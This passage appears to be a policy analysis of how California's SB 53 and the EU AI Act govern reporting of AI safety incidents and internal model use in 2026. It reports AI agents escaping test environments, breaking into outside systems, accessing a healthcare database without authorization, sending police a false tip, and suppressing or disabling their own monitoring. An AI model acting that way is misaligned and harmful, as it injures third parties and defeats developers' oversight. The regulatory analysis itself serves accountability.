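State attorneys general tried to use general law to compel answers. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. The coalition thinks OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative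 Subpoena* (2026).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to his investigation with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. But OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the state cannot tell how many were serious without a fuller account from OpenAI.

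### Breakouts at other developers

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

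Mission Local and The Next Web both conclude that SB 53 did not cover the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta. They are probably right about the categories that require injury or catastrophe. The answer for the deception category depends on whether the models hid their conduct from their developers, which outsiders cannot judge without the logs.

Neither outlet mentions Anthropic or Meta reporting a breakout to a public authority, and neither lists Google among the companies that disclosed one. In July, KQED had named Google DeepMind among the developers that had not disclosed a breakout, but warned that one could still have occurred. Companies can report to Cal OES in confidence, so the lack of any public sign of a report is weak evidence that none was made.

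More cases emerged in the autumn. Four campaign groups list several in their lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026). In one, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorization. In another, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A false tip could plausibly get an innocent person hurt, but the loss-of-control category would apply only after that happened.

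On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean toward transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain, according to *California Attorney General Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, Head Topics' rewrite of a news report. California could enforce that promise under SB 53 only if OpenAI also wrote it into its frontier AI framework.

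### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, broke its internal policies, and misled its customers and the public about how safely it worked. He argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of those choices. According to the Associated Press, he also alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive the systems that monitor them, citing the company's October disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. What OpenAI disclosed comes close to the conduct described in SB 53's deception category.

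The suit nonetheless rests on older and broader law. Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other laws make unlawful. But Bonta has not brought a separate claim for failing to report a critical safety incident. Snow's testimony would have made such a claim awkward, since OpenAI could have quoted one state office against another.

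Bonta's choice of law affects how much money is at stake. He seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum penalty for a single unreported incident. A court could count violations very differently, for example by the number of people misled. The other remedies probably matter more to OpenAI. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

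In the complaint, Bonta also argues that safeguards are essential partly because developers are racing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. To show urgency, he quotes a public warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". The warning does not measure how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The comparison with other laboratories has some merit, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. When International Business Times UK reported on the case, no court had ruled on either claim.

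## Which incidents must AI developers report to the European Union?

The European Union requires developers to report a wider range of harms than the three American states do, and it sets no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the duty to report begins only after harm has occurred, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that a company is still testing. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 raised both problems just as the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules.

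Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These providers are roughly the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models and place them on the EU market. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the provision in full.

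### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- death or serious damage to someone's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

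A company must report an incident to the EU if it causes even one death. It would probably also have to report an escaped model that destroyed $300 million worth of data, which SB 53 would not require if nobody was injured. SB 53 also has no counterpart to the EU's category of fundamental-rights harm. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a model that exposed thousands of medical records might cause a serious incident even if no patient was physically harmed.

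Companies could easily dispute whether an incident meets the other terms. A two-day power cut is serious, but if engineers fully restore the supply, a company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The Act also gives no figure for how much harm to property counts as serious. DLA Piper notes that industry has broadly criticized the definition for leaving many of its terms vague or undefined.

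The words "directly or indirectly" extend the duty to harms several steps away from the model. Suppose a software supplier uses a model to write code for hospital pumps, and an error in the code makes a pump give a patient a dangerous dose. The model seems to have led to the harm indirectly, even though the supplier, the pump manufacturer and the hospital all acted between the model and the patient. The model's developer might never hear about the injury unless one of those organizations told it.

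Another difficulty is that the definition covers incidents involving an AI *system*, while Article 55 puts the duty on the provider of a *model*. A model is the trained component of a system, which also includes the software that makes the model usable. The difference rarely matters for an agent, which is a model connected to tools and so almost certainly a system. It could matter if someone stole a copy of a model's weights from a server, because no AI system would have malfunctioned. Recital 115 supports a wider reading, under which the provider should report if the "development or use of the model causes a serious incident". However, recitals can only help courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty on their own.

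### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

Article 55 leaves most of the reporting procedure unspecified. Independent experts supplied the details in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code whose final text appeared on 10 July 2025. Its Commitment 9 sets out how signatories should find, document and report serious incidents.

Signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers, users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities. This could help the developer in the hospital example learn of the injury. They must also consider the Code's listed methods for monitoring released models, such as watching software repositories and public forums. Those methods are less useful for unreleased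 models, whose only users are usually the developer's own staff.

A full report contains nine items, to the best of the company's knowledge:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available that shows the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
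7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any related patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses.

California requires only four items. The root-cause analysis would give the AI Office much of what Arnold and Llerena found missing from the state laws. If a company does not yet know something, it must say so in its report. The level of detail depends on the severity of the incident.

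The initial report must include the first seven items. Its deadline depends on the type of incident the model led to and is counted in days from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
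| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company can exceed these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. They apply even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the related systemic risks. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

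### Stolen weights and near misses

The five-day deadline covers events that SB 53 largely does not. The Code defines exfiltration as an unauthorized person, or the model itself, accessing a model's weights or transferring them out of secure storage. A company that found its model had copied itself to an outside server would therefore have five days to report. In California, it would usually have to report only if someone was injured.

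However, a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary says the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's wording. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and did nothing visible with them, the developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred. The AI Office could answer that the theft was serious harm to property, although the developer would still have its own copy. It could also argue that the drafters would hardly have set a deadline for breaches if they didn't consider them serious incidents. Whatever the Act requires, a signatory that ignored the deadline would have trouble claiming to follow the Code.

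The Code also covers near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they review their safety frameworks and identify risks, and must include relevant data on them in any later report of a connected serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss when it happens. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for the training firm Future Prep, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses. The AI Office might therefore learn of a series of near misses only after a connected serious incident has occurred.

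### The template and the separate rules for high-risk systems

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the items in Commitment 9. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which matters to a company unsure whether an incident qualifies. The law firm also found no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three.

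This template is easily confused with another that the Commission drafted for high-risk AI systems, which the Act considers a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 73 will require providers of these systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Articles 73 and 55 both use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). But the draft guidance on Article 73 does not address the separate duty in Article 55, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes, so it can't settle what "indirectly" means for the developer of a general-purpose model.

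The deadlines also differ. Article 73 sets a general limit of 15 days, with 10 days for a death and two days for the most severe cases, according to the practitioner's guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. It has no five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. If a company built a high-risk system on another company's model, one accident could trigger both duties, and the two companies would report to different authorities.

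### Signatories, non-signatories and fines

OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, as Hennis notes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 9.

Meta must still report serious incidents if it provides a model with systemic risk, because the duty comes from the Act. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonized standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. It could propose different deadlines or a shorter form, and the Commission would decide whether they were adequate. Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act, because by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

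The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and order changes. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for an unreported incident in California. The higher fines mentioned in some press accounts, up to €35 million or 7 per cent, apply to other violations, such as the use of prohibited AI systems. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber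 large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission

Commission officials said on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about break-ins by their models before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office under the Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Cal OES concluded that the same attack fell below California's threshold.

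OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so the Code's five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. The company met that deadline by notifying the Commission before its public announcement on 21 July, though an informal briefing is not an initial report, which must contain seven items. If the formal report was late, OpenAI could argue that the Commission had no power to fine it for missing a deadline that passed before August.

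It is less clear whether OpenAI reported two other incidents. In one, between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. When reporters asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. Swissinfo and Hennis took him to mean a report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's quoted words do not name the incident, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

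Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to report the wiki incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental-rights law. Some agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site, but filling a dormant wiki with messages is hard to describe as serious harm to property.

The other case involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly, but noted that the law is unclear about how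 severe an incident must be before it must be reported. If the agents tried to break in and failed, the incident was probably a near miss, which neither the Act nor the Code required OpenAI to report.

Outsiders revealed both incidents. The Commission did not have to wait for a company's report before asking questions, whereas in California, Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to demand a developer's logs. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office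 can evaluate the model itself.

Regnier took a sharper tone on 11 September, saying it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report without independent confirmation, says the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. As of mid-October, the Commission had not announced a breach or a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

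### Incidents before a model reaches the market

The investigation may depend on when the Act begins to apply to a model. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think the Act does not cover the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But a Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

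The experts' argument is simpler. OpenAI and Anthropic were running internal evaluations, and an exemption for testing would mean little if it disappeared whenever a test went wrong. The Commission could reply that agents attacking live systems on the internet were operating in real-world conditions, whatever their developers had planned. But the exception for real-world conditions seems to be meant for deliberate trials, and it doesn't fit an accidental escape well.

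Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess risks from the *development* of their models as well as from their sale and use. The Code likewise applies Commitment 9 to the whole life of a model. These provisions need not conflict with the exemption, because companies keep training and testing new versions of models they already sell. The duty could cover that later development without covering a model that has never reached the market.

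The answer may therefore differ between models involved in the same incident. If one of the models behind OpenAI's agents was already available in the EU, OpenAI would have a much weaker claim to the exemption for that model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions were available there.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but warns that the Act may not cover future ones. The gap could be widest for models a company builds only for its own researchers. Under recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A break-in at another company might well affect someone's rights, but if an unreleased model sabotaged its developer's own experiments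 and never touched an outside system, the developer would have a strong argument that it did not have to report the incident to the AI Office.

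## What must developers tell regulators when no incident has happened?

If a company trains a model and uses it for months in its own research without an accident, the incident rules don't require it to report anything. But California and the EU also impose duties based on how capable or risky a model is, and these apply even if the model has harmed nobody. California requires large developers to send regular summaries about their internal use of models, but the developers largely decide what the summaries include. The EU requires far more detail, most of it when a company is about to put a model on the market.

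### California's internal-use summaries

Section 22757.12(d) of California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells Cal OES in writing. SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable", and it gives the agency no express power to reject a schedule. A developer could argue that yearly reporting is reasonable because the law requires it to review its safety framework only once a year. It could then start using a new model internally in January and not tell Cal OES until December.

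The word "any" causes a bigger problem. If a laboratory gives a new model to all its researchers and never studies whether this could lead to a catastrophe, it has no assessment to summarize, so the section, read literally, doesn't require it to send anything. The state could argue that a quarterly deadline makes little sense unless legislators expected companies to make regular assessments. But this section doesn't explicitly require an assessment, and legislators could easily have added that requirement.

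SB 53 doesn't set minimum contents for the assessment or the summary either, although it requires four items in even the short incident report. A company doesn't have to name the model, say how many employees use it or for what, or describe the tests it ran. One developer could send 20 pages of test results as its summary, and another could send a single paragraph stating that it had reviewed its internal use and found the risk low. Cal OES repeats the statutory sentence on its reporting page without listing what a summary must contain.

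The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million if a large developer fails to transmit a "compliant document". To win, he would probably have to show that the company had made an assessment and left it out. Nobody outside the company knows which assessments exist, so he would need an insider or a subpoena to find out.

According to the September 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and instead required confidential summaries to Cal OES. Confidentiality lets a company describe an unreleased model to the agency without revealing it to rivals, and Cal OES must limit access to staff who need to know. But outside researchers cannot compare different companies' summaries or notice that one is missing.

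These summaries matter most for models that a company never releases. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and giving someone access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A model that only the company's own researchers use therefore doesn't need a transparency report. The internal-use summary is the only regular document about it that SB 53 requires the company to send to the state.

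### The duty to follow a published framework

The law can indirectly require companies to assess internal use. A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, which must cover internal use. If the company promises in its framework to do an assessment before using a model extensively in its own work, it must do the assessment and then send Cal OES a summary.

That chain depends on what the company promised. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject but sets no standard for the approach. A court could enforce a framework's commitment to assess every internal model before wide use, but it would have almost nothing to enforce if the framework only allowed the company to assess internal models where appropriate.

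A company can also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could weaken a promise up to 30 days before announcing it. The company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

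The ban on materially false or misleading statements fills part of the gap. A company that told Cal OES its internal use posed little risk, after its own staff had concluded the opposite, would break the law unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that described the reassuring tests and omitted the alarming ones might also be misleading. But a company that makes no assessment and sends no summary has made no statement for the ban to cover.

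### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over this duty began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The commitments came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rates models by their dangerous capabilities and sets safeguards for each level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as also requiring High-rated models to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model might deceive its developer, hide its abilities or sabotage safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before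 the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for such models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

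The dispute therefore concerned internal use. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring would be inadequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI probably did not comply with it.

OpenAI's own reading also had a weak point. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on expert judgment and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It took the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason to do without the safeguards, although it had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

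Some evidence in the system card suggested that the condition might have applied. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". These observations don't prove that the model met OpenAI's unpublished standard for long-range autonomy, but they make it less clear that it did not. The Midas Project similarly noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

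Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He argued that a company may adopt whatever safety plan it likes, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which would help OpenAI defend its claim of ambiguity if the state accused it of misleading the public about its compliance. The exemption doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. To rule on such a failure, a judge would have to decide what the published wording required, and might give little weight to what OpenAI privately intended. The law has no rule for resolving unclear wording, though, and a company that drafts its own obligations has an obvious reason to leave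 some of them vague.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release appears to have followed, so the meaning of "comply with" remains untested. Publication did let an outside group compare the framework with the system card and object within days, which outsiders cannot do with a confidential summary.

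### What the current frameworks promise about internal use

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how it meets its legal obligations. In its opening pages, OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If the Midas Project made the same complaint today, OpenAI could answer that SB 53 no longer requires it to follow the Preparedness Framework. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply to both frameworks.

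OpenAI's new framework covers internal use narrowly. Its procedures for assessing and reducing risk apply to models that OpenAI has released. They also apply "in some cases internally", with respect to risks from models circumventing oversight. SB 53 mentions circumvention of oversight as one example of a risk from internal use. Another would be an employee using an unreleased model to design a pathogen, which OpenAI's wording does not clearly cover because the model would not be circumventing oversight. The passage that sets out this scope also doesn't specify which internal cases are included.

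It is more definite about what happens when OpenAI assesses a model. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve continued development and internal use, and it documents why the risk is acceptable and what could foreseeably change that. A written justification of this kind for an internally used model looks very much like an assessment that Cal OES should receive in summary. (The framework's loss-of-control tiers also refer to AI self-improvement.)

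Anthropic had already separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones in December 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to comply with SB 53 and covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. The company argued that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows. The law does this for the compliance framework, because a company must publish and justify any material change to it, but not for a voluntary policy.

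A company may reasonably want to keep the documents separate so that it can try ambitious safety practices without risking a penalty each time one proves unworkable. But readers must then check which document a promise appears in before concluding that California can enforce it.

The law requires companies to give Cal OES the schedule they choose for their internal-use summaries, but they don't have to publish it, so the public may never learn which ones report quarterly and which report once a year. A company may disclose more. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer that includes a separate section on internal-use risk reports. A real company could use such a section to commit to a schedule and a list of contents. The Attorney General could then enforce both, since the company would have to comply with its own framework.

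### New York and Illinois

Large developers in New York should have much the same duties from January 2027, including following a published framework. The main difference may be in the regulator's powers. New York's new office could plausibly use its rule-making power to list what a summary of internal-use risk must contain, and Cal OES has no comparable power.

In Illinois, the independent audits could matter more. An auditor with access to internal documents could find that a company had promised an assessment and never made it, or that a short summary left out the most worrying results, while Cal OES would see only the summary. How useful the audits are for unreleased models will depend on whether auditors examine internal use as closely as they examine products.

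### The EU's notification when a model crosses the threshold

Developers' first duty under EU law can begin before a model is finished. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it learns that the model will. A model normally meets this condition by passing the 10^25 training threshold. Companies usually know early because they plan large training runs long in advance. If a company concludes on 1 March that a model will exceed the threshold, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training will continue until the summer.

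The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If a company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

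SB 53 has no equivalent of the European notification. The Commission learns from that notification alone that a large model exists or soon will, but not how the company plans to use it.

### Frameworks and Model Reports under the EU Code

Regulators learn much more through the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that have signed its safety chapter must write a framework for how they assess and reduce systemic risk. They must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before they put the model on the market. In the example above, a company that notified the Commission on 15 March would have until 12 April. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days, whereas California relies on the version the company publishes.

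The framework must contain forecasts. For each systemic risk, a company generally divides models into tiers by capability, and it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. If it came to expect a more dangerous model in six months instead of two years, it would have to update the estimate to keep its framework accurate.

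Companies must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. A material change in how the company develops models is one such ground if the change could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months.

A second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, deals with a particular model. The company sends it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. It must include:

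- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would foreseeably undermine that conclusion;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the techniques and assets the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models;
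- how future models may differ in their capabilities and behaviour;
- material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes training much more efficient.

Unlike the Californian summary, the report must contain specified information, and the AI Office can ask for more examples from any relevant evaluation. A company must provide the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version explaining why it decided to proceed and how the risk landscape has changed.

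The company must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate. If a company first used a model to answer programmers' questions and later had it run experiments overnight, that might be a material change in use. An update should follow "within a reasonable amount of time", and the company must give it to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

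A company must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one the company has already assessed. Even so, the AI Office will normally hear from a leading developer on a fixed timetable that the developer cannot choose.

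These duties have two limits. Only signatories have accepted the Code's procedures, so a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The first Model Report is also due only when a company puts a model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never need its own report, however much of the company's AI research it does. It could still appear in another model's report as one of the AI models the company intends to use for further development, but the Code requires only a "high-level description" there.

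### Alerts, information requests and evaluations

Besides what companies choose to write, the Commission can receive warnings from a scientific panel of independent experts set up under the AI Act. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the provider. The experts can include information they gathered on their own initiative.

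No one has to send the panel anything, so its warnings will depend on what its members can find. Published test results might be enough to show that a released model is dangerous, but they would seldom show what a company is doing with an unreleased one. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, but it must justify the request and show that it needs the information for its tasks.

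An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but the Commission may use its investigative powers after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 91 it can demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request, but it doesn't have to.

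The AI Office made its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, and it did not need a qualified alert or a finding that any company had failed to report an incident. The power to make such requests is probably the EU's greatest practical advantage over California, where Cal OES receives a summary and has no power under SB 53 to demand the assessment behind it.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to make up for insufficient answers from a company or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code, through its programming interface or other technical means. An evaluation could test a company's claim that a model cannot work independently for long periods. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, outsiders had to judge that claim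 largely from OpenAI's account.

The Commission has no general right to inspect AI laboratories. A request under Article 91 must relate to the provider's duties or the panel's tasks, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed, for example, a company's records of how researchers use an unreleased model. Such a request would also raise the dispute over whether the Act covers models that have not reached the market.

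## Who else may warn the authorities, and are they protected?

Under the duties described so far, the company decides whether an incident qualifies and what its report contains. A regulator will rarely ask for a document it has no reason to think exists. Someone who works at the company or tests its models under contract could alert the regulator to such a document.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize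 the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Legislators have since given some insiders better protection, but it varies with their job, their employer, where they work and whom they tell.

### Covered employees in California

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. The section lets covered employees report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage) or a breach of SB 53's reporting and transparency duties.

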